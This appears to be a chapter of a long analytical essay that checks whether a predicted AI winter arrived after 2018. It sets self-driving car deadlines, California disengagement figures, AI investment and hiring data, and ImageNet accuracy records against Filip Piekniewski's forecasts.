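These papers may also exaggerate how much deep learning the cars contained, because research groups publish new networks more readily than the routine code in a working car. The Uber papers don't specify which of their networks, if any, were on the road in March 2018. Waymo did not describe the planner that ChauffeurNet temporarily replaced. Baidu released its code and its test mileage, but Fan and colleagues did not report the number of takeovers. None of these companies' papers counted road failures separately for perception, prediction, planning and maps. Without those counts, outsiders could not work out how much of the delay to blame on neural networks.

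## Road-test reports, missed deadlines and company closures, 2018–2020

Anyone could compare the dates executives had promised with what reached the road, though the research papers could not show which part of a self-driving car was holding it back. The Economist made this comparison in October 2019, in an article the Star Tribune also ran as *So where are all those driverless cars?* (2019). In May 2019, Brooks had quoted a similar list of Elon Musk's promises from Victor Luckerson's article on the website The Ringer.

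| Who promised, and when | Promise | Due | Outcome by the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2015 | Teslas with "complete autonomy" | 2017, with regulators' approval a year later | Every Tesla still needed an attentive driver |
| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | No such drive took place |
| Ford, 2016 | A self-driving car | 2021 | In April 2020 Ford moved the launch to 2022, citing the pandemic |
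| Waymo, January 2018 | A self-driving ride-hailing service | 2018 | A limited service in Phoenix, mostly with safety drivers; driverless rides for the public from October 2020 |
| General Motors, 2018 | A fleet of Cruise cars without steering wheels or pedals | 2019 | GM gave up the date in mid-2019 |
| Musk, April 2019 | A million Teslas that can drive with nobody paying attention | 2020 | None |

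Uber had also expected to have 75,000 autonomous vehicles on the road in 2019, a plan that Brooks later cited as another failure.

Tesla missed its deadlines entirely. In February 2018 Musk told investors that the company could already have made the coast-to-coast drive, but only with code so specific to that route that it would not have worked on others. Piekniewski took this as an admission that the technology did not exist. He also repeated a rumour that Tesla had tried the drive and needed about 30 disengagements.

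Waymo's missed deadline is harder to judge. In *The world's longest and toughest ongoing driving test* (2018), Waymo said it was preparing to launch the service that year, and a service did open. But in May 2019 only 400 approved people could use it, according to Brooks, and in October The Economist found safety drivers still at the wheel on some of the easiest streets in the world.

Some executives revised their expectations in public. Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, acknowledged that the industry had "overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles". Chris Urmson, who had led Google's car project and now ran the start-up Aurora, had once hoped that his young son would never need a driving licence. By 2019 he was talking about a timescale of 30 to 50 years. Brooks took this as a forecast for Level 5, but a reader replied under his post with interviews from the same spring in which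 Urmson expected small services within five years, followed by a wider rollout over 30 to 50 years.

### How California counts disengagements

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its public roads to report their disengagements each year. These reports are the closest substitute for the failure counts missing from the research papers. The state defines a disengagement more narrowly than engineers do, counting an event only if the system detects a failure in its own technology or if safe operation requires the test driver to take over immediately. Each reporting year runs from December to November.

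The disengagement rate is the number of disengagements divided by the miles driven in autonomous mode. Insurance Journal's *Fewest Human Interventions for Waymo's Autonomous Car Tests in California* (2018) reports that Waymo drove 352,545 miles with 63 disengagements in 2017. This works out to 0.18 per 1,000 miles, or one every 5,596 miles.

| Reporting year | Waymo, miles per disengagement | Cruise | NVIDIA |
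|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,244 | – | – |
| 2016 | 5,128 | 54 | – |
| 2017 | 5,596 | 1,254 | 4.6 |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 5,205 | 20.1 |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 | 11.0 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 | 24.3 |

The first two Waymo figures come from Waymo's *Disengagement Report* (2016), and Cruise's first figure comes from Electronic Design's *California releases report on Waymo autonomous-vehicle disengagements*. The later figures come from yearly tables in The Robot Report, a trade publication. Crowe (2021) compiled the last of these tables in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*. Other outlets' figures differ slightly.

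Waymo's 2016 filing also sorts its 124 disengagements by cause. It attributes 51 to a "software discrepancy", 30 to an unwanted manoeuvre, 20 to a perception error, 10 to another road user's recklessness and 6 to a wrong prediction. The other seven involved weather, roadworks, emergency vehicles or debris. Perception, the stage most dependent on deep learning, was the stated cause of about one in six. The true share may be higher, because "software discrepancy" is a vague category and perception errors can also cause unwanted manoeuvres.

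The same filing also supports the pessimists' case in another way. Waymo's disengagement rate fell by three-quarters that year, but nearly all of the drop came from the system detecting fewer failures in its own technology, such as a broken wire or an odd sensor reading. Those fell from 0.64 to 0.07 per 1,000 miles. The rate at which drivers had to take over for safety, which is closer to a measure of driving skill, fell only from 0.16 to 0.13.

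### Why one company's rate cannot be set against another's

Companies have a lot of freedom in deciding which events to report. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode many thousands of times in 2016, and the company judged nearly all of these events to be routine, partly by replaying drivers' takeovers in simulation. Templeton noted in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) that a replay may reveal anything from no problem to a collision. A company that reports every takeover will look far worse than Waymo even if its cars drive equally well. Piekniewski himself pointed out this difference in *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2018 update* (2018).

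A single company's way of counting disengagements can also change. Cruise's cars averaged 7,635 miles per disengagement in the first half of 2019 and 20,110 in the second. Cruise credited upgrades and revised testing procedures, according to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*, but outsiders could not tell how much of the gain came from better software. Apple's miles per disengagement rose from 1.1 to 118 in a single year while it cut its test driving by 90%, which looks much more like a change of method than a hundredfold improvement in its cars.

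Routes matter too. Cruise tested mostly in San Francisco, while Waymo drove mainly in the Silicon Valley suburbs. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder, claimed that a minute of testing in the city was worth about an hour in the suburbs. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but most people who have driven in both would agree that they differ.

NVIDIA's row is based on too little driving to measure much. The company tested two cars in California in 2017 and drove them 505 miles, according to the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. Piekniewski was right that its cars could not go ten miles without a disengagement, but he was comparing a small experiment with fleets that drove hundreds of thousands of miles. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* had already warned that companies used their permits for different purposes, and that only Waymo and Cruise ran large, general-purpose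 programmes.

The reports also leave out a great deal of driving. California's Department of Motor Vehicles explained that companies need not include driving in other states, on private tracks, in simulation or below Level 3 (California DMV, 2020). Waymo did most of its large-scale driving around Phoenix, so its best software hardly appears in the data. Tesla reported 12.2 miles for 2019, although it demonstrated its self-driving technology to investors that year. In *Autonomous vehicle safety myths and facts, 2020 update*, Piekniewski (2020) suspected that the demonstration drives either did not count as autonomous or went unreported.

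The DMV says the reports are not meant for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about the technology. Claims Journal's *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate* (2020) reported that Vogt called them "woefully inadequate" for most other uses. Waymo's opinion of the reports changed with its results. Waymo (2019) announced that its disengagement rate had halved and that this showed its cars were getting better. A year later, when the rate had improved by only 20 per cent, the company argued that its values would fluctuate with release timing and geography, and that this "invalidates time-series comparisons", according to The Robot Report's *Self-driving vehicles drove nearly 2.9M test miles in California* (2020).

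That last objection applies to the doubling in 2018 as much as to the slow year that followed, so it is a problem for optimists as well as pessimists. Even so, the figures are the only public series from the period. Comparing a company with its own past is safer than comparing it with a rival, if both the fleet and the change are large.

### Was anyone improving exponentially?

Exponential progress means growth by roughly the same factor each year. In May 2018 Piekniewski wrote that he could see none in the miles between disengagements "for pretty much every big player in this field". His data ran to November 2017. Waymo's figure had quadrupled in 2016 and then risen by only 9 per cent, which looks like a stall. But the figure for Cruise, the second-largest tester in the state, had risen twenty-threefold in a year, from 54 miles to 1,254.

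In his February post, three months earlier, he had called the plateau "not a very strong trend", based on one or two data points, and said Cruise was perhaps an exception. He left these caveats out of the post that went viral.

The next three reports went against him. Between 2017 and 2020 Waymo's figure grew more than fivefold, an average of 75 per cent a year, with yearly factors of 2.0, 1.2 and 2.3. Cruise's grew almost twenty-threefold, nearly tripling each year on average, with yearly factors of 4.2, 2.3 and 2.3. NVIDIA's rose overall but almost halved in 2019. *California DMV Disengagement Stats Are In* (2022), by IDTechEx, a consultancy that sells technology forecasts, found that the top three companies' performance had more than doubled every year from 2015 until 2021, when it grew by a factor of 1.5, though Waymo's own figure did not double every year.

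Chance alone is very unlikely to explain the rise in Waymo's average miles per disengagement from 2019 to 2020. The 95 per cent confidence interval was about 11,000 to 16,100 miles in 2019, based on 110 disengagements, and about 19,600 to 48,400 miles in 2020, based on only 21, so the two do not overlap. Choosing quieter routes during the pandemic could still have produced part of the increase.

Some other reported gains are not trustworthy. Baidu went from 206 miles per disengagement in 2018 to 18,050 in 2019, ahead of Waymo, but the 2019 figure was based on only six disengagements. Piekniewski thought the numbers looked "cooked" and suggested that a company could produce such a result by driving in circles on a well-marked freeway for a few sunny weeks. There is no proof that Baidu did that, but he was right to leave Baidu's figures out of his argument.

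By March 2020 Piekniewski was extrapolating trend lines on a logarithmic plot, and he concluded that a safely deployable car was at least ten years away if the trends held. A straight line on such a plot represents exponential growth, which he had been unable to see two years earlier. But he expected the curves to flatten unless AI had a real breakthrough, and he thought Waymo's curve had already flattened. Waymo's figure more than doubled in the next report.

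His other point still holds. By Templeton's rough numbers, human drivers have a minor accident about once every 100,000 miles and a police-reported one about once every 500,000. If every disengagement would otherwise have been a crash, which is certainly too harsh an assumption, Waymo's miles between disengagements would have had to grow by 75 per cent a year for about five more years after 2020 to match the police-reported rate. Progress could be exponential and the promised dates still out of reach, because the cars had started so far below human drivers.

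### Who cut back, and what they blamed

Several companies meanwhile closed, sold their self-driving work or spent less on it. Cruise had the clearest technical problems. Piekniewski quoted an October 2018 Reuters report that Cruise's cars had difficulty telling whether objects were moving and that the company had already missed mileage targets. "Nothing is on schedule," a source at GM told Reuters. When GM abandoned the 2019 date, Cruise said it needed more time for testing.

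In September 2019 Morgan Stanley lowered its estimate of Waymo's value by 40 per cent, to $105 billion, citing delays in the technology. This was an outside estimate, and Waymo lost no money when it fell. Such estimates depend on assumptions about profits many years ahead, so a short delay can reduce them by billions. Even the reduced figure was very large for a business with so few customers.

Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz cars, announced that autumn that it would spend less on robotaxis. Its chief executive, Ola Källenius, explained that making the cars safe was proving harder than expected and that it was unclear what they would earn. Templeton had warned that car makers had reason to welcome a slower race, but Daimler was cutting its own budget, not just expressing pessimism about other companies' budgets.

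The immediate problem for Drive.ai, a Californian start-up, was a lack of cash. Piekniewski recounted that Apple bought it in June 2019, mainly for its staff and reportedly days before the money ran out. Drive.ai's cars averaged 84 miles per disengagement in 2018 but only 53 in 2019. This weak record may well have discouraged investors, so it is hard to separate the company's financial problems from its technical ones.

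Starsky Robotics, which was developing trucks that drove themselves on some stretches and were driven remotely by a person on others, shut down in early 2020. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, published an essay on the reasons. According to Brad Templeton's *Starsky Robotics is very open about why their robotruck company died* (2020), they included deep learning's failure to live up to its hype, the wishes of venture capitalists, the oddities of the trucking business and a lack of interest in safety. Seltz-Axmacher also doubted that anyone else would succeed with robotic trucks soon. Templeton had advised the company before it started.

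His account is the best testimony the pessimists have, because he had built the product and he blamed the learning method itself, the training of networks on labelled examples. None of the other companies went that far. But he also named three other causes, at least two of which would have hurt a company with perfect software. A founder explaining a failure to investors and former staff also has reason to blame a problem that every competitor shares.

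The two largest sales came in 2020. Amazon bought Zoox, a robotaxi start-up, for $1.2 billion, and in December Aurora took over Uber's self-driving unit. As part of the deal Uber, though the seller, invested $400 million in Aurora in return for shares. Crowe reports both sales but gives no reason from either seller. Uber was losing a lot of money and the pandemic had sharply reduced demand for its rides, so money was the most likely motive, but its self-driving unit had also never recovered from the setback of the Arizona crash.

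Zoox's test results suggest a technical difficulty. Its cars went 1,923 miles per disengagement in 2018, 1,596 in 2019 and 1,627 in 2020, while the distance they drove more than tripled. Waymo and Cruise pulled far ahead over the same period. The pandemic halted much of the industry's road testing for part of 2020, while a start-up with no income still had to pay its engineers. Of the companies discussed here, only Ford publicly named the pandemic as the main reason for its delay.

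### Money raised in the same years

Investors kept funding self-driving companies, which raised more than $1.6 billion in February 2019 alone, according to The Robot Report. The same article mentioned a warning from Waymo's chief executive that the cars might take decades to become common. In March 2020, six months after Morgan Stanley cut its valuation of Waymo, the company announced $2.25 billion from its first funding round open to outsiders. Weeks later, Piekniewski suggested that such rounds might be the last big ones for a long time.

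These sums count against the claim that missed deadlines were enough to drive capital away, at least by early 2020. Waymo's backers still put in money after its launch had disappointed. The sums do not show that the technology worked, however. Piekniewski noted that Tesla had raised money in May 2019 on the promise of a million robotaxis, so some investors were paying for a forecast that turned out to be worthless.

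### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Brooks made a much stronger claim in May 2019, writing of experimental deployments on public roads around the world that "they all have safety humans in the vehicle."

Brooks's statement was wrong, or at best out of date, as a description of every test. Waymo was already testing cars with an empty driver's seat in a quiet part of the Phoenix suburbs in 2018, as even Piekniewski accepted in his addendum that June. In February 2019 Templeton wrote that Waymo had authorised limited operations there without a safety driver. Some of the early tests did have an employee in the back seat, so Brooks was right for part of that period if "in the vehicle" is read strictly. Waymo held a permit for the same kind of testing in California but reported no driverless miles under it for 2019.

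His claim holds up better for services. In May 2019 no member of the public could hail a car, choose a destination and ride without staff on board, which were his conditions for an autonomous taxi. Later that year Waymo began offering driverless rides to some passengers and journalists around Phoenix, with staff monitoring remotely.

In early 2020, Piekniewski went to a local festival where Waymo had invited him to take a ride. Waymo had assigned four cars and ran out of rides within two hours. He concluded that the whole thing was a show, since a company with working technology would have kept the rides going all day. Four cars at a festival are weak evidence for or against the technology, and Waymo said that month that it was serving thousands of riders in Phoenix, most of them presumably still with a safety driver.

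In October 2020 Waymo opened its driverless service there to the general public, almost two years after the date it had set and only in a small area with good weather. Brooks had said in 2019 that nobody was doing this. VSI Labs' *2020 Year-End Review* (2021) records that Tesla released a test version of its "Full Self-Driving" software to a handful of customers two weeks after Waymo's opening. Tesla's system still required a driver who was ready to take over.

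### Shrinkage or consolidation

The California data give a rough measure of the industry's size, though they cover one state and leave out most trucking. Axios' *By the numbers* (2019) puts test mileage at about 500,000 in 2017 and 2.05 million in 2018. Mileage rose to nearly 2.9 million in 2019, then fell to about 2 million in 2020, when Waymo's driving dropped by more than half during the pandemic. The number of companies reporting test miles was 28 in 2018, 36 in 2019 and 29 in 2020. The industry tested about as much in 2020 as in 2018 despite the pandemic, which is evidence that it was not collapsing.

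Ownership consolidated as Apple, Amazon and Aurora took over teams that could not or would not continue alone. Of the companies described here, only Starsky closed without a buyer. Test driving in California became less concentrated, however. Waymo and Cruise's combined share of the state's autonomous miles fell from about 85 per cent in 2018 to about 70 per cent in 2020, because Waymo drove less and smaller companies such as Pony.ai and Zoox drove more.

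By the end of 2020, the sector had lost several weak companies and much of its credibility, but it had kept its leading developers and could still raise large sums of money. A harsher contraction came later. Oreskovic's *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (October 2022) described a once red-hot sector that seemed to have lost its way. Road tests continued even so, and companies covered more than 9 million miles in California in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026).

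## Investment, hiring and publication figures, 2018–2020

California's records cover one use of AI in one state, but an AI winter is a fall in funding and interest across the whole field. Several organisations published yearly totals of the money going into AI. Their worldwide totals can differ by a factor of two for the same year, mainly because they count different companies as AI companies, but all of them rose in 2018 and all but one rose in 2019.

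### What the totals count

The best-known totals come from the AI Index, a yearly Stanford University report that gathers figures from commercial databases and public records. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019*, private investment in AI start-ups grew from $1.3 billion in 2010 to $40.4 billion in 2018. This total covers money that private companies raised from investors, excluding companies that received $400,000 or less. A larger total, corporate investment, adds acquisitions, stock-market flotations and purchases of minority stakes. Neither total includes what Google or Facebook spends on its own laboratories.

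The index used the analytics firm Quid to identify AI companies. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises a presentation by Quid's Daria Mehra, who distinguished companies that produce new AI from those that apply it and from "posers" that only write AI in their company information. Posers probably adopt the label when it attracts money and drop it when it doesn't, so totals like these may exaggerate both booms and busts.

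Later editions also changed the figures for earlier years. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) lowered its figure for private investment in 2018 to $36.6 billion and put 2019 at $38.7 billion, a rise of 5.7 per cent. Combining the older edition's figure for 2018 with the newer edition's figure for 2019 gives a fall of 4 per cent instead.

The revision to corporate investment was much larger. VentureBeat's *AI Index 2019 assesses global AI research, investment, and impact* (2019) reported a total of more than $70 billion for 2019, including $34 billion of acquisitions. The 2021 edition of the AI Index gives $48.9 billion for the same year. Private investment hardly changed, so nearly all of the difference came from acquisitions, public offerings and minority stakes, which fell from about $41 billion to about $10 billion. Presumably the compilers had become stricter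 about which acquisitions counted as AI deals.

Corporate investment then rose 40 per cent in 2020, to $67.9 billion, but private investment accounted for less than a fifth of the increase. Most of the rest came from acquisitions, such as Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, which makes networking equipment for data centres. The index links the takeovers to the pandemic, which hurt small businesses and drove consolidation. A rise in total corporate investment can therefore partly reflect distress among small businesses.

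Other databases define AI differently. VentureBeat's *AI startups raised fewer funding rounds in 2019* compares Crunchbase, which counts start-ups with tags such as "machine learning", with PitchBook, which also counts areas such as computer vision and robotic control. VentureBeat's *AI startup funding hit new high of $26.6 billion in 2019* gives worldwide figures from the research firm CB Insights. Two other series appear to cover only American deals. VentureBeat's *AI startups raised $18.5 billion in 2019, setting new funding record* (2020) gives figures from PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), and Chapman's *VCs Plowed a Record $9.3 Billion Into AI Startups Last Year* (2019) gives figures from PwC and CB Insights.

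| Series, in billions of dollars | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index, 2019 edition | – | 40.4 | 37.4 (to 4 November) | – |
| AI Index, 2021 edition | 23.0 | 36.6 | 38.7 | 42.2 |
| PitchBook | 21.5 | 41.9 | 31.8 | – |
| Crunchbase | 14.3 | 21.5 | 24.7 | – |
| CB Insights | 16.8 | 22.1 | 26.6 | – |
| PitchBook and NVCA, United States | – | 16.8 | 18.5 | – |
| PwC and CB Insights, United States | about 5.4 | 9.3 | – | – |

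The 24 per cent fall in PitchBook's worldwide figure for AI funding in 2019 is the only clear decline. The American figure it compiles with the NVCA rose 10 per cent that year, even though American venture funding as a whole dipped. If both figures define AI in the same way, funding outside the United States fell by almost half, from about $25 billion to about $13 billion. According to the AI Index, a few Chinese firms had raised exceptionally large sums in 2018, so the fall probably marked the end of a spike in Chinese funding. It is poor evidence that robotaxi delays in Arizona and California had frightened investors.

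### The share that went to cars

Piekniewski had called autonomous vehicles the "focal point" of AI investment without giving a figure. The 2019 edition of the AI Index partly supports this, reporting that they received more private investment than any other sector, $7.7 billion, or 9.9 per cent of the total. Its text dates this investment to "the last year", but a note under the chart gives the period as January 2018 to October 2019. The longer period must be right, because $7.7 billion is 9.9 per cent of $77.8 billion, the sum of that edition's 2018 and 2019 figures.

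That is about $4.2 billion a year. In 2020 autonomous vehicles received $4.5 billion, or 10.7 per cent of AI investment, second to drug discovery. Investors put about a tenth of their AI money into self-driving cars both before and after most of the deadlines had passed.

A tenth of private investment is too little to cause a winter directly. If autonomous vehicles had received nothing in 2018 and all other investment had stayed the same, the total would still have been about $33 billion, well above the $23 billion of 2017. A collapse in self-driving could have caused a winter only by scaring investors away from the other nine-tenths. The true share was probably higher, since private investment excludes what car makers and Alphabet spent on their own programmes, but these budgets would have to be enormous to change the conclusion.

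### Signs that did fit a cooling

The pessimists' best evidence was the fall in the number of newly funded AI companies. The 2021 edition of the AI Index shows that number falling every year after a peak in 2017. Tech Brew's *AI investment more than doubled to $93.5 billion in 2021* (2022), which draws on the 2022 edition, gives 1,051 for 2019, 762 for 2020 and 746 for 2021. The 2019 edition had reported a rise, with more than 3,000 companies funded in 2018, but that figure appears to include companies that had raised money before, so it could rise while the number of new companies fell.

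Piekniewski had said that seed money would dry up first, and Chapman reported a drop in the year Piekniewski wrote. Seed deals fell from 39 per cent of AI deals in 2017 to 30 per cent in 2018, and the total number of deals fell for the first time since at least 2013, so the number of seed deals fell by at least 23 per cent. An analyst at CB Insights blamed overcrowding, because free open-source software had made it easy to start an AI company. On that account, investors had not lost faith in AI but were choosing among too many similar start-ups.

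Later figures support the analyst's view. The number of newly funded companies was still falling slightly in 2021, when private investment more than doubled, so the drop in new start-ups did not predict a drop in investment.

A second sign is that private investment in AI outside drug discovery fell by about a fifth in 2020, from roughly $36 billion to $28 billion. Total private investment still grew 9.3 per cent, to a record, because drug discovery took $13.8 billion, about 4.5 times its 2019 amount. The pandemic probably explains much of both changes, since it made drug research urgent and put off investors elsewhere. Even so, the record total alone does not show that AI as a whole was thriving.

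Hiring figures were also mixed. American employers posted 325,724 AI jobs online in 2019 and 300,999 in 2020. The AI Index reports a fall of 8.2 per cent, but the two counts give 7.6 per cent. The AI share of all postings also fell, for the first time in six years, and it fell in every category of AI skill. These figures come from Burning Glass, which collects job advertisements from more than 45,000 websites. It added more sites in 2020, so the hiring figures in the 2019 and 2021 editions of the index are not directly comparable either.

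The index gives two possible causes, the pandemic and a more mature job market in the United States. The pandemic alone doesn't explain the decline well, because a slump that cut all hiring equally would have left AI's share unchanged, and the share did not fall in Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand or Singapore, which also had the pandemic. AI hiring in the United States may therefore have cooled somewhat. However, LinkedIn's measure of how often members with AI skills or AI jobs start work for a new employer rose during 2020 in all 14 countries in the sample, including the United States.

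Mentions of AI also fell on companies' earnings calls, by 8.5 per cent in 2020, to 4,734. Executives had the pandemic to discuss that year, and AI still came up twice as often as big data, cloud computing and machine learning combined. Mentions of big data had fallen 57 per cent since 2017 although companies still used large amounts of data, so even a much larger drop in mentions need not mean a drop in spending.

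The most direct evidence of the pandemic's effect on AI investment is a survey by the consultancy McKinsey. Half of the respondents said the pandemic had not affected their company's AI investment, 27 per cent reported an increase and fewer than a quarter reported a decrease. Respondents in car making were among the most likely to report an increase, along with those in one other industry. The respondents worked for companies that use AI and were mostly not the venture investors whom Piekniewski expected to leave. The survey therefore shows steady demand from customers, which makes a general loss of confidence less likely, but investors may still have retreated.

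### Conferences, papers and government budgets

Attendance and publication figures show no cooling. NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) drew about 8,500 people in 2018 and about 13,000 in 2019. It had more than 20,000 registrations in 2020, but it was held online that year, which made attending much easier, so the jump is weak evidence of greater interest. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers quadrupled between 1998 and 2018, growing by about 7 per cent a year on average. The number of AI journal papers then rose by about a fifth in 2019 and a third in 2020.

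Publication counts respond slowly to changes in funding. A paper published in 2020 may be the work of a doctoral student who chose the subject in 2016, and journals can take a year or more to publish. The counts could keep rising for some time after funding began to fall, so they are useful mainly for confirming a winter that the funding figures already show.

Steve Hanson had advised watching government money. The 2019 edition of the AI Index put planned American federal spending on AI research at $4.98 billion for fiscal 2020, including $506 million at DARPA. About $4 billion of the total was Bloomberg Government's estimate of defence spending, made by searching budget documents for AI terms. The White House first ordered agencies to count their AI spending in February 2019, and there is no earlier total on the same basis to tell whether spending rose or fell.

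### Did one death halve the number of investors?

Piekniewski's rule that each death caused by a self-driving car would halve the number of venture capitalists likely to invest in AI is the only part of his theory that gives the size of an effect. He wrote it less than three months after Elaine Herzberg's death, which is the obvious test of the rule. If half the investors had left and the others had spent as before, venture funding for AI would have fallen from about $5.4 billion to about $2.7 billion in 2018. PwC and CB Insights counted $9.3 billion that year, a rise of 72 per cent. *AI Winter Sets In* cited that figure as a sign of enthusiasm that could end in a collapse.

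The rule is about the number of investors, however, and fewer investors can spend more money. To reach $9.3 billion, the remaining half would have had to spend 3.4 times as much each. The number of deals is a better check, since it should drop sharply if half the investors leave. Axios' *Artificial intelligence startups record funding* (2019) gives CB Insights' count of 513 AI deals in the second quarter of 2018, which began two weeks after the crash. That was a quarterly record, and it still stood a year later.

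Investors had negotiated many of those deals before the crash, so 2019 is a fairer test. CB Insights counted more than 2,200 deals worldwide that year, up from about 1,900. PitchBook's count fell 1.3 per cent, to 2,899. Crunchbase's fell 22 per cent, from 3,200 to 2,500 (VentureBeat's article gives 28 per cent, apparently because it divided by the 2019 count). Even the largest of these falls is less than half of what the rule requires, and Crunchbase recorded more money invested in 2019 than in 2018.

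The rule should also have affected companies like Uber's self-driving unit the most. Yet the largest American AI deal of 2018 was a $500 million round for the robotaxi start-up Zoox in July, four months after the crash. The crash may well have put off some investors, and none of these series tracks investors individually. But it had no visible effect on AI funding as a whole, so the rule is wrong even if read as an exaggeration.

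### How long a lag the forecast can claim

Piekniewski's defence was that hype is a lagging indicator, "often by quite a bit". This can explain full conferences and cheerful headlines, but not rising venture funding, because in his account investors leave first.

Total private investment grew in both 2020 and 2021, which counts against the argument that large later rounds are slow to fall because existing backers keep their companies alive. Start-ups typically raise money again after 18 months to two years, so the shortage of seed deals in 2018 should have affected the larger rounds by 2020 or 2021.

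A somewhat longer delay has a precedent. DARPA dropped its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, and the budget line that included its basic AI research was falling by the early 1990s. If the 2018 crash is the equivalent event, a similar lag of about five years means the winter should have begun by 2023.

The forecast cannot be tested if its time limit is much longer than five years. Venture capital slumped after 2000, in 2008 and 2009, and again in 2022, so funding would very probably fall within ten years whatever happened to deep learning or self-driving cars. Piekniewski set no time limit. Even with a limit of five years, the fall would have to be steeper in AI than in other industries to count as an AI winter.

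### Investment from 2021 to 2026

Private AI investment reached $93.5 billion in 2021, according to Tech Brew's account of the AI Index. On later counts it fell by about a quarter in 2022 and slipped again in 2023, as interest rates rose and investors cut venture funding in most industries. This was the closest thing to a funding winter since 2018, but it lasted two years, left investment well above its 2020 level, and followed a general retreat from risky companies rather than a failure of self-driving cars. Investment then rose far past its old peak, led by generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that private investment grew by 127.5 per cent in 2025 and that the number of newly funded companies, the pessimists' best evidence in 2018, rose by 71 per cent. AI to ROI (2026), in *The 2026 Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index Report*,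 gives the 2025 total as $344.7 billion, which implies about $151.5 billion for 2024. Generative AI companies received $170.9 billion of the 2025 total, and the remaining $173.8 billion was more than all private AI investment in 2024.

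## Vision benchmarks, GPT-2, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2

Investors can keep funding a method that has stalled, so rising investment is not evidence that deep learning was improving. Piekniewski thought it had stalled, and his evidence came mostly from image recognition, the task for which self-driving cars most needed neural networks. Published test scores are a good way to check that evidence. The next large advances came in language and biology, which few of the pessimists were following.

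### Computing power and image recognition

In a section of his May 2018 post headed "Deep learning (does not) scale", Piekniewski responded to "AI and Compute", a chart that OpenAI had published that month. The chart showed how much computation had gone into training well-known networks since AlexNet, the Toronto network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. The one that used the most was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go. According to *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018), it had taken 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet, and the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months.

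Piekniewski pointed out that two famous successors to AlexNet on the chart, VGG and ResNet, had levelled off at about ten times its computation. He thought image classification had "pretty much saturated" by a hundred times. The points far above these belonged mainly to programs that play games, which can generate endless practice data by playing themselves. He concluded that simply enlarging AlexNet would not give proportionally better results. Researchers had to fiddle with the design of each network, and extra computation was of little use without ten times as much data, which in practice only simulated games could supply.

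Piekniewski repeated the argument with a larger figure in late 2019. He wrote that the computing power available to AI had grown some ten-thousandfold since 2015, yet top-1 accuracy on ImageNet "had barely moved". Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which a program's first guess is right, a stricter measure than the contest's, which allowed five guesses.

The comparison does not work because it sets the computation used by one group of programs against the test scores of another. The ten-thousandfold growth is for the largest experiments of any kind, which were mostly game-playing programs. When he read the chart a year earlier, he estimated that the image networks had used between ten and a hundred times AlexNet's computation.

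The scores had also risen more than he thought. This table gives the approximate best published top-1 accuracy at the end of each year. The 2012 and 2013 figures come from averaging the answers of several networks, and the later ones come from single networks.

| Year | Network | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Wrong first guesses per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 63 | 37 |
| 2013 | Refined versions of AlexNet | 66 | 34 |
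| 2014 | VGG (Oxford) | 75 | 25 |
| 2015 | Inception-v3 (Google) | 79 | 21 |
| 2016 | ResNeXt (Facebook) | 81 | 19 |
| 2017 | NASNet (Google) | 83 | 17 |
| 2018 | ResNeXt, first trained on Instagram photos (Facebook) | 85 | 15 |
| 2019 | Noisy Student (Google) | 87 | 13 |
| 2020 | Vision Transformer (Google) | 89 | 11 |
| 2021 | CoAtNet (Google) | 91 | 9 |

From 2015 the accuracy column rises by two points a year. This looks nearly flat on a chart that runs from 0 to 100, but the same gain removes a larger share of the errors when accuracy is already high. Going from 63 to 65 per cent would have removed one error in eighteen, whereas going from 89 to 91 removed two in eleven. Errors fell by about a sixth a year between 2012 and 2015, by a tenth a year between 2015 and 2017, and by about a sixth a year again between 2018 and 2021. Piekniewski was writing at the end of the slowest period, so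 the slowdown he noticed was real. But more than a third of the errors had gone since 2015, a period in which he said accuracy had barely moved.

The 2018 record was published in the same month as his post. Facebook's researchers first trained their network to predict the hashtags on 3.5 billion Instagram photos, which needed no paid labellers, and then trained it on ImageNet. This contradicts his claim that only game simulators could supply so much data. The result also partly supports him, because Facebook used almost 3,000 times as many images as ImageNet contains and made only about an eighth fewer errors than the previous record holder.

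Researchers at MIT estimated in 2021 that at least 6 per cent of ImageNet's test labels are wrong. A program that scores 91 per cent has probably learned some of the labellers' mistakes, so the last few points in the table are less certain than the early ones.

### Fresh images and street scenes

A more serious doubt is whether the scores would carry over to images outside the test. Researchers had used the same test images for years and kept each new design partly because it did well on them, so the whole field could have been tuning its networks to one set of photographs.

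In 2018, Benjamin Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, and three colleagues tested whether image classifiers did as well on new images as on the original ones in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They gathered about 2,000 new images, following the original collectors' procedure as closely as they could, and tested 30 existing classifiers on them. All 30 did worse, most by 4 to 10 percentage points. The accuracy of VGG and ResNet models fell from about 93 per cent to about 85, so they made roughly twice as many errors on images meant to be of the same kind.

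A car never sees the same image twice, so the drop in accuracy on new images suggests that published scores overstated how well the networks would do on the road, even without snow or low sun. But the newest and best classifiers lost the least. If researchers had merely been fitting the test set, the most heavily tuned networks should have lost the most, so the improvement was real even though the scores were too high. Recht's group repeated the exercise with ImageNet the next year and found drops of 11 to 14 points, again with the better networks staying ahead.

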